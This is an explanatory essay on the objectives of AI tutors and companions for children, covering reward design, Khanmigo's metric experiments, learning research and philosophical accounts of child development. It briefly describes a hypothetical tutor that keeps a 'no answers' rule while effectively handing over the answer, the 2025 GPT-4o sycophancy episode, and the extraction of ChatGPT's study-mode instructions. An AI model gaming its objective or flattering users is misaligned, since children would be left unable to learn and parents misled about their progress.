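# What an AI tutor or companion for children should optimise for

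## What it means to give an AI tutor an objective

An AI tutor is a program that helps a pupil with schoolwork through conversation. Most current tutors run on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The pupil types or speaks, and the model replies with a question, a hint, an explanation or the answer. An AI companion uses the same technology to offer company, such as chat, sympathy or play. The objective of a tutor or companion is whatever its developers built or instructed it to bring about. Developers rarely aim directly at a child's development, because it takes years and is hard to measure. They choose something they can measure quickly instead, and most of the difficulty comes from the difference between that measure and the child's development.

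Suppose a nine-year-old is stuck on 1/2 + 1/3. She added the tops and the bottoms to get 2/5, and the tutor marked it wrong. What the tutor should do next depends on what its makers want.

If they want minutes of use, the tutor should keep her talking with a story about pizza, a badge, or a new game just as she is about to close the tablet. It hardly matters whether she finds a common denominator, and if she understood quickly she might leave. If they instead want a correct answer now, the tutor can tell her to type 5/6 and be done in ten seconds.

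A tutor built so that she can add fractions alone next month would behave quite differently. It might ask whether 2/5 is more or less than a half. It is less, so it can't be the sum of a half and a third. The tutor would let her look for a piece that fits into both halves and thirds, help less on the next problem, and return to the topic some days later. That day's session would probably look worse, with more mistakes and some complaints.

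### Where the objective sits

Developers can give a tutor an objective through the reward used to train it, the written instructions it runs on, or the metrics a company uses to choose between versions.

An AI tutor's first objective is its training reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT is trained. The model writes responses to a prompt, the developers rate them using a set of reward signals, and an update makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. The reward function is the rule that turns a response, or a whole session, into a number. OpenAI's signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's written principles (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. These signals are sensible for a general assistant, but they don't measure what the user can do unaided a month later. In *Towards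 Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, a Google report, Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024) point out that the "helpfulness" developers train for is often at odds with learning, since students can get homework answers without the practice and wrongly believe they have mastered the material. Some researchers now train tutors on rewards designed for teaching instead.

Written instructions are cheaper and quicker to change. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a tutor made almost entirely this way, with instructions that the company wrote with teachers and added to its ordinary model. The programmer Simon Willison got the model to print them, and the extract in his *OpenAI: Introducing study mode* (2025) includes the line "Guide users, don't just give answers." The instructions also tell the model to pitch explanations at a tenth-grade student if the user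 does not give a level, which is reasonable for a product built with college students in mind but far too advanced for a nine-year-old. OpenAI acknowledged that relying on instructions alone produces some inconsistent behaviour, and said it planned to train the behaviour into the model later. Users can also switch the mode off mid-conversation.

Product metrics are easy to overlook as an objective because nobody writes them into the model. The best public description of their use comes from Khan Academy, an American non-profit whose tutor is called Khanmigo. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) explains that staff test a change on live traffic for one to two weeks and launch it if the metrics improve. They ran more than 40 such experiments in five months. For practice exercises, the main metric is next-item correctness,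 which is how often a pupil who has used Khanmigo on one problem gets the next problem in that exercise right, in the same session, without using Khanmigo again. Repeatedly selecting changes this way pushes a tutor towards whatever the metric measures, much as a training reward would. The team values metrics that move within a week or two, and a measure of whether a pupil can still do fractions a month later cannot move that fast. Khan Academy has also studied standardised test scores, but they are not among the live metrics it uses to improve the tutor.

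A company's stated metric can sound closer to the user's interest than it is. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI plays down time spent and clicks, and says it cares more about whether people leave "having done what you came for" (though it also watches how often they return). The nine-year-old came for the answer, 5/6, so a tutor could meet that standard by supplying it, even if the child didn't learn how to work it out.

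The objectives set in these places can conflict, as they did publicly in April 2025. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, which is flattering or agreeing with users to please them. An update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, so the company launched it. Within days it edited the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) as a stopgap, and then withdrew the update. This account is OpenAI's own early assessment of its mistake, and it concerns a general assistant. But a tutor would combine the same elements if it had a rule against giving answers, a reward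 that included children's ratings, and a launch decision based on how many children came back.

Two metrics on the same dashboard can also conflict. One change to Khanmigo cut the rate at which it gave away the final answer by about 86%. It also raised the number of turns per conversation by about 8% but lowered cognitive engagement, the team's measure of whether pupils are thinking or merely asking for the answer, by about 18%. Udeshi and colleagues suspect that pupils who no longer got the answer just kept asking for it. A company would therefore have judged the change a modest success if it tracked turns, but rejected it if it tracked only cognitive engagement.

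### Atkinson's four ingredients

Researchers treated teaching as an optimisation problem long before language models existed. Around 1970, the psychologist Richard Atkinson was running computer-based reading lessons for first-graders. *Ingredients for a Theory of Instruction* (Atkinson, 1972) lists four things a designer must specify before anyone can work out the best way to teach. These closely match the parts of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of making choices step by step when chance partly decides the results.

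| Atkinson's ingredient | Part of the decision process | For 1/2 + 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| A model of the learning process | States, and transitions between them | Whether she can add unlike fractions, and how likely a given hint is to change that |
| The admissible instructional actions | Actions | Ask a question, draw a fraction bar, show a worked example, state the answer, wait |
| The instructional objective | What the reward is for | Minutes, a right answer now, or adding fractions alone next month |
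| A scale of costs and payoffs | How large the reward is | What success is worth, less the time and frustration it takes |

A transition gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything relevant about the past. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the best policy collects the most reward on average over some number of steps, called the horizon. Tutoring is more complicated because nobody can see the state. The tutor sees only what the child writes, and must guess from that what the child knows.

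Atkinson's model for teaching German vocabulary shows how much depends on the reward. Each word is in one of three states: unknown (U), known temporarily (T) or known more or less permanently (P). A student always translates words in T or P correctly and never translates words in U correctly. Studying an unknown word moves it out of U with probability *c*, and a share *b* of those moves go straight to P. The word therefore moves to P with probability *bc* and to T with probability (1 − *b*)*c*. Atkinson assumed that the student would forget the words in T within a week, so he set out to maximise the number of words in P at the end of the session.

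We can crudely treat adding unlike fractions as one such item and let *b* and *c* depend on the kind of help, which Atkinson's did not. In an invented example, telling the child the method gives *c* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, so she has a 90% chance of getting a repeat of the problem right today and a 9% chance of knowing it permanently. If letting her work it out with hints gives *c* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.5, the chances are 60% and 30%. For the same child and the same available actions, rewarding right answers today favours telling her the method, while rewarding permanent knowledge favours hints.

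Atkinson found something similar when he calculated how to divide computer time among a class learning to read. Maximising the average predicted score raised it by 15% over giving everyone equal time, but increased the variance by about 15%, because the fast learners pulled further ahead. Maximising the average while keeping the spread no wider than it would have been without the computer raised the average by 8% and reduced variability by 6%. He never put these policies into practice, so the results are predictions from a model, but his conclusion that one should compare several objectives before choosing one does not depend on the exact figures. He also wrote that costs and payoffs, the fourth ingredient, are fairly easy to set over the short term but "virtually intractable over the long term".

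### Performance and learning

Psychologists describe the difference between T and P with the terms performance and learning. Performance is what a child can do now, with whatever help is present, while learning is a lasting change in what she can do later without that help. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of evidence for the distinction and defines learning as change that supports long-term retention and transfer. Retention means keeping knowledge over weeks, months or years, and transfer means applying it beyond the situations and tasks met in training (Pan and Bjork, 2020). For the nine-year-old, retention is being able to add 1/2 + 1/3 in November, and transfer is using that skill to work out how much of a cake is left.

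The classic reason for separating learning from performance is that each can change without the other. In 1930 Tolman and Honzik put three groups of rats through a maze every day for 17 days. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and one found it only from day 11. Until then the third group made about as many errors as the group that never found food. Once the food appeared, their errors dropped almost at once to the level of the group that had always been fed, so they had been learning the maze without showing it. In 1929 Krueger found that people who kept studying a list of words after they could recall all of it remembered more of it up to 28 days later, although their scores during study could not rise any further. A tutor rewarded only for correct answers would gain nothing from that extra practice.

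Practising the same thing over and over usually improves performance during the session, while spreading the practice out usually does more for learning. Soderstrom and Bjork say that the conditions producing the most errors in practice are often those producing the most learning. If that holds for fractions, rewarding a tutor for a child's success within a session would sometimes favour the method that teaches less. More data from the same session would not correct this bias. Nor would asking the child, since learners tend to judge what they have learned by their current performance.

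### Proxies, Goodhart's law and specification gaming

A proxy is a measurable quantity that developers use in place of their actual goal. For example, next-item correctness is a proxy for whether a child will be able to add fractions next month. It is a reasonable proxy because the child has to solve a new problem by herself.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. When nobody is steering them, children who get the next fractions problem right mostly understand fractions. But suppose a company spends a year choosing tutor versions by the share of children who get the next problem right. Some of the chosen versions will teach better. Others will drill the step the next problem needs, so that a child gets 1/2 + 1/5 right by copying the pattern and forgets it within days. Both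 kinds raise the share of right answers, so it no longer shows which tutors teach better.

A measure can therefore be good for grading a tutor but bad for training one. *The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026) puts this as "measurement validity does not imply optimization validity" and identifies one way it happens. Many teaching scores rate each decision separately, against a fixed description of the learner, and then average the ratings. A tutor gets the highest average by finding the single best decision and repeating it. If a worked example is the best move for a beginner, the top-scoring lesson on 1/2 + 1/3 consists entirely of worked examples. Any teacher would want the child to try the problem herself after the second example, but the score doesn't reward this because every decision is rated as if she were still a beginner.

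Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective while defeating its purpose. Suppose a tutor must never state the final answer and is rewarded when the child gets the problem right. If the problem is a half plus a third, it might write that a half is three sixths and a third is two sixths, then ask what three sixths and two sixths make. This keeps the rule, but the tutor has done all the work with fractions and left the child only to add 3 and 2, so it has effectively handed over the answer. The system need not intend to deceive anyone, because training makes whatever scored well more frequent. Children look for loopholes too. Udeshi and colleagues report that when they make Khanmigo better at withholding answers, some pupils soon find new ways to get the answers, and part of the improvement disappears.

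When a tutor disappoints, its objective may be wrong, or it may be right but badly measured, and the two problems have different remedies. Minutes of use are a wrong objective, because a company can already measure them to the second and better measurement would only make the tutor more efficient at keeping the child on the tablet. Being able to add fractions unaided next month is a reasonable objective, but whether the child gets the next item right is an imperfect measure of it. A delayed test or a less familiar problem would help. A simple check is to imagine the quantity measured without error and pushed as high as possible, then ask whether a parent would be pleased. The check applies to how a company uses a number, so the same number can fail it in one use and be harmless in another. Right answers today are a poor goal in themselves, but they are useful evidence when combined with a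 slower measure, such as a delayed test.

### Tutors and companions

An AI tutor's task can end. Once a child can add fractions, she should need the tutor less, at least for fractions, and an adult can check by asking her to work out 1/4 + 2/5 on paper without the tablet. A companion offers the conversation itself, which has no obvious finishing point and no equivalent test. A designer who wants to know whether the companion did the child any good therefore has little to go on besides how often she used it and whether she seemed to like it.

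One system can be both tutor and companion within a minute. The girl types 2/5, sees that it is wrong, and writes that she is stupid and hates school. The tutor's next sentence is about how she feels instead of denominators. Some developers try to limit how far a system acts as a companion. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* announced a version for 13- to 17-year-olds in August 2026, and the company's head of youth and families says in Engadget's *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* that the model should not call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings. Study mode is not the default in this version, although parents can schedule hours when it switches on, and the system tries to redirect teenagers who seem to be skipping their homework. Outside study mode, they are talking to a general assistant with different instructions about whether to give them the answer.

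## What children's development could mean as a goal

The nine-year-old should clearly learn to add fractions. It is harder to say what a tutor should do for a ten-year-old who is gifted at mathematics but would rather draw. Suppose his parents have set aside forty minutes after school for an AI tutor, and he finishes the exercises in ten and starts drawing dragons on the tablet. The tutor could offer harder problems, let him draw, turn the drawing into geometry or end the session. Somebody would have to say what development is before better measurement could help decide which of these serves it.

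Lawyers, philosophers and education theorists have given several accounts of what education and upbringing are for. To use one, a designer would need to know whether its list of aims is complete, whether one aim can take priority over another, whether anyone could observe progress, and who decides.

### The best interests of the child

The account with the most legal weight is the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989). Most countries have ratified it, but the United States has not, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* notes. Article 3 requires welfare institutions, courts, administrative authorities and legislatures to make the child's best interests "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children.

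That wording makes best interests only "a" primary consideration, so other considerations can compete with them. Article 3 also doesn't define best interests or give a period over which to judge them, so both parents could cite it in good faith even if one is thinking of the boy's earnings at thirty and the other of his happiness this afternoon. The list of institutions doesn't clearly include a company that sells a tutor to families. The standard still has some use, since anyone who accepts it has to give a reason that concerns the child, and subscription sales alone would not be enough.

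Article 29, on education, is more specific. Education should develop the child's personality, talents and abilities "to their fullest potential", according to the text in the Right to Education Initiative's *Aims of Education*. It should also develop respect for human rights, for the child's parents and culture, and for other civilisations, and prepare the child for responsible life in a free society. But no child has time to develop every talent fully, and the article does not rank them.

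### Capacities and purposes

*Educational Goods* (Brighouse, Ladd and colleagues, 2018), by two philosophers and two social scientists, starts from the idea of a flourishing life. Educational goods are the knowledge, skills, attitudes and dispositions that help a child's own life, and other people's lives, go well. Education can provide only opportunities to flourish, since luck and the child's later choices also play a part. *Educational goods and values*, a related article by the same authors, names six capacities that everyone should have in a modern society: the capacities for economic productivity, personal autonomy, democratic competence, healthy personal relationships, treating others as moral equals, and personal fulfilment.

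Their account of autonomy is relevant to the boy who draws. When parents press an autonomous child hard towards a particular occupation, she knows enough about the alternatives and about herself for the pressure to have only a small influence on her choice. She may still choose the occupation they wanted. A capacity is of little use to someone who never uses it, so educators should also encourage the disposition to use it, but in moderation. A disposition to work, for instance, should leave room for friends and leisure.

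In *Good education in an age of measurement*, the educational theorist Biesta (2008) distinguishes three purposes of education. Qualification gives children the knowledge, skills and understanding to do things. Socialisation makes them members of existing cultures and political orders. Subjectification is how they become somewhat independent of those orders. One mathematics lesson can serve all three purposes. A pupil learns a method (qualification), and she learns from the subject's prominence in the curriculum and the tests that mathematics matters (socialisation). She may also come to use mathematical reasoning to question received opinion, or see division as a problem about fair shares (subjectification).

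Biesta also complains that the word "learning" has crowded out "education". Learning is a process, and the word alone doesn't specify what a child should learn or why. Distinguishing learning from performance doesn't solve this problem, because tests of retention and transfer can show that a child has learned something even if it is trivial. MacAllister (2016) remarks on Biesta's reluctance to say what the aims of education should be. Biesta's reason is that people in a democracy should keep arguing about them.

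### An open future and a good childhood

The philosopher Joel Feinberg considered upbringing from the standpoint of the adult the child will become. In a 1980 essay, which Millum examines in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014), he argued that adults hold some of a child's rights in trust until the child can exercise them. A two-month-old can't walk down the street, but anyone who cut off his legs would violate in advance his right to do so. Similarly, adults should not make a child's important life choices before he can make them himself. Feinberg called this the child's right to an open future.

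He is less clear about how open it should be. In one place he wants children to grow up with "as many open options, opportunities, and advantages as possible", but elsewhere he objects only when adults close off "certain key options".

Millum finds problems with both versions. If parents had to keep open as many options as possible, a mother would wrong her son by taking a job in a city where the school is adequate but has no music lessons. That is hard to believe. Requiring parents to keep open only a reasonable range of options is more sensible, but then somebody has to decide which options matter, and the right itself provides no way to do that.

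Millum also doubts that we can work out what children are owed from the rights of adults. Respecting autonomy means respecting what an autonomous person decides now. For example, someone who wants to borrow a pen needs the owner's consent now, whatever the owner said yesterday or would say tomorrow. But a small child has not yet made any autonomous decisions for adults to respect.

Feinberg's argument mainly concerns the adult a child will become. Gheaus (2015), in *The 'Intrinsic Goods of Childhood' and the Just Society*, argues that childhood also has value in itself. She discusses Samantha Brennan's thought experiment about a pill that instantly turns newborns into adults. If childhood were only preparation, there would be little reason to refuse the pill, and a successful adulthood could make up for any amount of childhood tedium and stress. Gheaus thinks few people would accept these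 conclusions. In her view, play helps children acquire skills, but it would belong in a good life even if it didn't.

Some philosophers hold what Gheaus (2021), in *Childhood*, calls the deficiency view, which holds that children's immaturity and dependence make childhood worse than adulthood, and that adults could in principle enjoy everything good about it. Its opponents point to abilities that fade with age, such as artistic creativity, which peaks in childhood except in people who go on making art. The makers of a tutor don't need to settle this argument. Even if play is just as good for adults, children depend on adults to leave them time for it, whereas adults can arrange their own.

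### A proposal for designers

The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Beyond the Engagement Trap* (2026) addresses the makers of AI products directly. The Center, which works on children's media, wants them to replace four common features:

- **Interactive with relational.** The system stops trying to hold the child in a feedback loop and encourages her to turn to friends, parents and teachers.
- **Personalised with pluralistic.** It introduces perspectives she has not met, where a personalised system reflects her past behaviour back at her.
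- **Adaptive with developmental.** It no longer adjusts itself to maximise time spent. It helps when she needs help, and withdraws that help as she becomes competent.
- **Intimate with equity-oriented.** It is open about how it interprets her feelings, keeps artificial intimacy within bounds and gives her a say in how her most personal information is used.

The Center adds that a child should be able to understand, at her own level, why the system responds as it does.

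Designers can act on this list more easily than on "flourishing", because most of it describes how a product should behave. The list doesn't say what the child should become competent at. Oddly, the Center explains "equity-oriented" in terms of transparency and control rather than fairness between children. It also mentions early evidence that products built on developmental principles are more engaging over time, but cites no study. A company that adopted the principles for that benefit would still be pursuing engagement.

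### Weighing and observing the aims

| Account | Is the list complete? | Can one aim give way to another? | Can anyone observe progress? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Broad headings, with "best interests" undefined | Probably, but Articles 3 and 29 give no order | Only once somebody defines the terms | Courts, authorities and legislatures |
| Brighouse and colleagues | Six general capacities, plus other values such as the goods of childhood | Yes, by judgement | Easily for test scores, poorly for much of the rest | Whoever makes the educational decision |
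| Biesta | Three purposes without fixed content | They overlap and can conflict | Easily for skills, hardly for subjectification | Continuing public debate |
| Feinberg, as Millum reads him | Mostly the choices an adult will face | Not if every option must stay open | A closed option may show early, the rest only in adulthood | Parents and the state, as trustees |
| Gheaus | The value of childhood, not every aim of education | Yes, between stages of life | Partly, since play and distress are visible now | Parents or the state, which is disputed |
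| Joan Ganz Cooney Center | Features of products more than aims for children | The Center does not discuss this | Yes for withdrawing help, less so for broadening a child's outlook | Designers, by default |

None of these accounts supplies weights. Brighouse and colleagues admit that they have no common scale for the parts of a flourishing life, and in their 2020 summary of *Educational Goods* they say they offer "no guidance for weighing values". Suppose that frequent, rigorous tests were the best way to raise children's scores and did no lasting harm. A school might still give up some of the gain to spare its pupils a miserable year, but how much is a matter of judgement. Researchers who study the cost-effectiveness of education sometimes get weights from panels of experts, and Brighouse and colleagues think this could work in principle for their own list. The weights would still be the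 panel's opinions, even if they looked precise in a formula.

Progress is also much easier to observe for some aims than for others. A test can show whether the boy can factorise a number, but not whether he treats other people as equals. Even researchers struggle with Biesta's terms. *Understanding Biesta's three purposes of education*, by Pinto Coelho, Ham and Jones, attributes this partly to contradictions between the purposes. Subjectification can also look like failure. Biesta suggests that resistance to heavy socialisation may be a sign of it, so a child who refuses an exercise may be tired, bored or starting to think for himself, and a session log would not show which.

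Biesta warns that people who measure only what is easy to measure end up valuing it because they measure it. Brighouse and colleagues argue that decision makers should also make their best guess about how a decision will affect the aims nobody can measure, because it will affect them whether or not anyone considers them.

### The boy who would rather draw

The boy has thirty minutes left. Article 29 supports developing his mathematical talent, and would equally support a talent for drawing if he has one, but it doesn't specify how to divide the time between them.

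Brighouse and colleagues would see value in each activity. Mathematics would probably raise his earning power, and he may find fulfilment in drawing. For the sake of his autonomy, he should see more of mathematics than school exercises before he gives it up, and he should be free to give it up if the pressure to continue comes mainly from his parents.

They would also consider the effect on other children. Some educational goods are partly positional, because their value in a competition for jobs depends on how much of them the competitors have. The boy is already ahead, so extra mathematics would partly serve to extend his lead. But a talented mathematician's work can benefit everyone. A tutor that considers only one pupil would miss both effects.

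Feinberg's essay gives conflicting advice here. He wanted education to help a child choose the life that best fits his "native endowment and matured disposition", and he wanted parents to respect early natural leanings. This boy is gifted at mathematics but leans towards drawing, and at ten his disposition has hardly matured. Millum adds that following a child's leanings isn't always good for the child, since a shy child gains from practice with people. Still, keeping the boy's future open requires that he not fall too far behind in mathematics to take later courses. Because he is gifted, the ten minutes he has already done may be enough.

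On Biesta's account, how the tutor responds matters as well as which activity it favours. If it treats drawing as a break from real work, the boy will learn that drawing doesn't count. Asking him what he is trying to draw would take his preference seriously. Biesta gives no rule for when a talent should override a preference.

Gheaus's view gives the strongest support for letting the boy draw dragons. On her view, his pleasure in drawing matters now even if he never draws as an adult, and it may matter more if this is the most creative period of his life. But her view does not settle how much time drawing may take from mathematics. She also accepts that adults may sometimes have to make children do what is good for them.

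A designer who followed the Cooney Center might have the tutor suggest that the child show the picture to his sister, and would avoid simply giving him more of whatever he did last time. His log could be used to justify more mathematics, because he is quick at it, and more drawing, because he keeps returning to it. The Center's four changes don't help the designer choose between the two subjects.

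The boy was drawing the dragon for no particular purpose, and a tutor that turned every drawing into mathematics would destroy much of what Gheaus values in such drawing. Turning the dragon into a lesson on scale or perspective might still satisfy everyone if the boy takes to it.

Together, the accounts rule out the extremes. Letting a gifted ten-year-old give up mathematics would close off too many options, and filling all his free time with it would take away part of his childhood. Most realistic choices fall between these extremes and require someone's judgment.

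### Who may set the goal

His parents have the most obvious claim, since they feel responsible for how he turns out and have spent years raising him. Brighouse and colleagues think that children often benefit when their parents have discretion, although parents' wishes can also conflict with a child's development. In *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing* (2003), Vallentyne ties parents' rights to the child's best interests and concludes that parents have significantly fewer rights over their children than people generally think. Asking a tutor to teach the boy mathematics seems well within those rights, but telling it to hide from him that art schools exist would be much harder to defend.

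Teachers can claim to judge what a particular child needs at a particular moment. Biesta's *What is Education For?* defends this kind of judgement and argues that accountability, demands for evidence and the changing status of students are reducing the room for it. A teacher might notice that a boy draws only when the work is too easy, which nobody drafting a law or a reward function could have foreseen. But a teacher's authority mostly concerns school, and she has little say over his free time.

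The state can represent children's interests whatever their parents are like, and in a democracy it answers to voters. Brighouse and colleagues hold that officials should sometimes give up a better education policy if carrying it out would require bypassing democratic procedures. A legislature can reasonably require every child to learn fractions, but it can hardly decide how a particular child spends an afternoon.

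The boy has a strong claim to decide how he spends the rest of his afternoon, but a weak one to decide whether he learns any mathematics. Gheaus reports that philosophers generally agree children are worse than adults at foreseeing the long-term results of their choices and lack stable commitments, which makes some paternalism permissible. But Millum thinks a child who can partly think for himself deserves some respect for his present decisions.

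Zhao, in *Designing for children's autonomy and agency in the age of artificial intelligence*, argues that designers should put children's agency, their ability to make meaningful choices, at the centre of AI systems. She warns that adults who assume children have little agency over-protect them and hold back their development, while adults who assume full capacity overlook their vulnerability. She also describes co-agency, a middle ground between children deciding alone and leaving decisions to others, in which other people support a child's ability to act. For example, the boy and his mother could plan a week with room for both mathematics and drawing. His wishes would be weaker evidence if the tutor had encouraged them.

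The company that makes the tutor has the weakest claim to decide how the boy should grow up. It doesn't know him, and neither his parents nor the voters chose it for that role. Yet it sets the defaults, which most families will probably leave unchanged.

### A thin goal or a rich one

One response is to have the tutor teach only the skills that a family or school has asked for. Families and schools have a recognised claim to choose the goal, and the company doesn't have to adopt a theory of the good life. Parents can check the result in the child's written work. A tutor teaching fractions needs information about the child's grasp of fractions, but not about the child's friendships or moods, and it can stop once the child has learned the skill.

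Rose Luckin, who studies educational technology at University College London, reaches a similar division of labour from a much broader view of education. In Social Science Space's *AI Tutors Support 16 Percent of Learning* (2026), she divides human intelligence into seven elements and argues that AI tutors serve only the first, knowledge about the world. The other six include working with others, knowing what one does and doesn't know, and managing one's emotions and motivation. She wants tutors to deliver academic content and give feedback on structured tasks, and wants schools to invest in teachers for the rest. She doesn't explain how she arrived at 16% (one element in seven is about 14%). She also asserts that AI tutors will always have these limits because they don't understand what evidence is. That claim is open to dispute, but her proposal doesn't depend on it, since parents might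 want people to teach their child how to argue and make friends even if software could do it well.

A narrow goal leaves out a tutor's effects on the rest of a child's life. Time spent on fractions can't be spent drawing, for example. If every session treats speed as success, the child may also learn that mathematics is about being fast. Rewarding the tutor only for progress in fractions would not discourage it from teaching this or from continuing past bedtime. Luckin has a similar worry on a larger scale, that enthusiasm for what tutors do well draws money away from everything else.

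A broad goal would cover the child's development as a whole. This is closer to what most parents want, and a tutor with such a goal might notice that a boy is bored or that a nine-year-old has started calling herself stupid. Companions seem to need a goal like this, because families usually don't install them to teach a particular skill.

But a broad goal gives a company great power with very little to check it. Someone has to decide what a good childhood is, and parents would have trouble telling whether the system was promoting one. If the company also decides how much each part of the goal counts, it could defend two hours of chat a night as personal fulfilment or practice at relationships. To pursue such a goal well, the system would have to watch the child's feelings and friendships closely, which is the surveillance the Cooney Center wants designers to give up. Brighouse and colleagues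 wrote their broad list for people who make decisions about schools, and even they did not think schools could achieve all of it alone.

The richer accounts are more useful for setting limits on a thin goal. People who disagree about what makes a good childhood can often agree on some things that spoil one, such as lost sleep, constant testing or having no time to play. Within limits like these, a tutor could aim to teach the boy the mathematics his parents asked for and leave the rest of his upbringing to the people around him. It would check that he had a secure grasp of the day's work and then end the session, so that he could get on with his dragons.

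## Engagement, time on task and points as goals

Engagement, meaning how much a child uses a system, is the easiest thing for a company to measure, so it tends to become the objective when nobody has chosen another. If a tutor's makers choose between versions by minutes of use, they will reject a version that sends children back to their other activities. But a company can't ignore engagement, because children have to use a tutor to learn from it.

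### How companies count use

Each time a child logs in, answers a problem or sends a message, the system records the time and her account in a log. Usage metrics are totals and averages from this log, and they depend on how the company counts. Suppose the nine-year-old opens the tutor at 4:00, answers problems at 4:02 and 4:03, leaves for a snack, and answers two more at 4:20 and 4:22. The company would record 22 minutes of use, or five if it discards gaps longer than five minutes, but neither figure measures whether she was thinking about fractions.

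Other common metrics are turns per conversation, the share of children who use the product on a given day, and the share who come back a week later. The threshold or denominator a company chooses can make the same product look like a success or a failure. In *Same researcher, opposite results*, the education journalist Jill Barshay (2026) describes Goblins, a mathematics practice site that an Arizona school district offered to 6,000 middle schoolers. Half of them solved at least two problems a week, which is unusually good for educational software. Only 6% used it for half an hour a week, a more commonly recommended amount.

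### How engagement becomes the objective

In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users the current version of a product and others a changed one, then compares a metric between the two groups. This is a sound way to find out which version raises the metric, but it can't show whether the metric is worth raising.

These tests detect changes in usage more easily than changes in correctness. Of the nine Khanmigo experiments that Udeshi and colleagues describe in detail, six produced a statistically significant change in turns per conversation, but only two produced one in next-item correctness. Turns can be counted in every conversation, whereas next-item correctness can be measured only for children who go on to try another problem by themselves. A team that launches whatever produces a clear result will therefore base many of its decisions on turns.

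Khan Academy guards against this by ranking its metrics. Turns per conversation is a secondary metric, so staff may accept a small drop in it to improve a primary one. When they moved the component that checks Khanmigo's mathematics to a newer model, turns fell by about 3.5%, which would have led a company that wanted longer conversations to reject the model. But cognitive engagement rose by about 19% and next-item correctness by about 3.4% (a gain only just distinguishable from zero).

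Most of these experiments also assign a version to each conversation rather than to each child, so one child may get version A on Monday and version B on Tuesday. This gives the team more data, but it can't show how several weeks with one version would affect a child.

A team can end up maximising engagement one launch at a time, even if the company has never written that down as a goal. Suppose it tests streaks, points and notifications for a fortnight each, finds that each brings more children back, and keeps all three. A streak counts the days in a row on which a child has used the app, and resets to zero if she misses one. By day 60 she has a lot to lose, so she may do one very easy exercise at bedtime to keep it. Points reward whatever action a programmer has attached them to. Notifications remind her to come back, and software can try several wordings and send whichever works best.

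### Gaming the system

Points also give the child an objective, and she can meet it as easily as a trained model can without doing what it was meant to encourage. A tutor might give ten points for each completed problem and offer a series of hints, the last of which states the answer. If she needs four minutes to work out 1/2 + 1/3 but only twenty seconds to click through to the last hint and copy 5/6, she earns points twelve times as fast by copying.

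In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), Ryan Baker, Albert Corbett and colleagues observed middle-school pupils "gaming the system" of a mathematics tutor, which means getting answers accepted by exploiting how the software works instead of thinking about the material. Some pupils abused hints in the way just described, and others quickly entered one number after another until the tutor accepted one. Pupils who frequently gamed the system learned less than those who didn't, and gaming was more strongly associated with poor learning than chatting or staring out of the window was. The study can't show that gaming caused the difference, since pupils who find the work too hard may both game more and learn less.

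Gaming is a problem for anyone designing an objective because it looks like diligence in a log. A pupil who clicks through hints is active, completes many problems and collects points, whereas one who stares out of the window completes nothing. Deducting points for hints would discourage the clicking, but it would also discourage a child who is stuck from asking for help.

### Rewards and later interest

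Points might do harm even when a child earns them honestly. In *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward* (1973), Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some children a certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. When the pens returned to the classroom a week or two later, without certificates, the children who had been promised one spent less time drawing than the others. The surprise certificate had no such effect, so the researchers attributed the drop to the promise rather than the certificate itself. A child who draws to get a certificate may conclude that the certificate was her reason for drawing.

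Psychologists have argued ever since about how general this effect is. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled more than a hundred experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (1999). They found that expected tangible rewards generally reduced how much people chose to do the activity afterwards, and that the harm was greater for children than for college students. Praise tended to increase interest, though less reliably in children. Judy Cameron, Katherine Banko and David Pierce disagreed in *Pervasive Negative Effects of Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation: The Myth Continues* (2001). In their analysis, rewards could increase interest in dull tasks, and the harm was confined to interesting tasks with certain kinds of reward.

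The two camps disagree more about which experiments to pool than about the data. Deci and his colleagues left dull tasks out of their main analysis because people have little interest in them to lose. A tutor can use both findings. If a child dislikes drilling times tables, giving her points for it may do little harm and may get her started. But it would be a bad idea to give a boy points for drawing dragons when he already draws for pleasure.

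It is less clear how far the experiments apply to an app. A badge for mastering fractions is partly a prize and partly information that the child can now do them, which makes it closer to praise. Participants in a typical experiment also received a reward only once or a few times, while a child using an app may collect points every day for years.

### An unused tutor teaches nothing

The best argument against leaving engagement out of the objective altogether is that some schools gave children a tutor and time to use it, and many of the children didn't use it.

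*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised trials of an AI reading tutor with 355 elementary pupils, most of them economically disadvantaged. One trial took place in after-school programmes and the other during the school day. Some pupils were assigned to use the tutor independently for at least two half-hour sessions a week. In this group, 39% of pupils in the first district and 47% in the second never used it. Average use across the whole group was 2.2 minutes a week in one district and 5.2 in the other. The tutor's maker says pupils need about 30 minutes a week.

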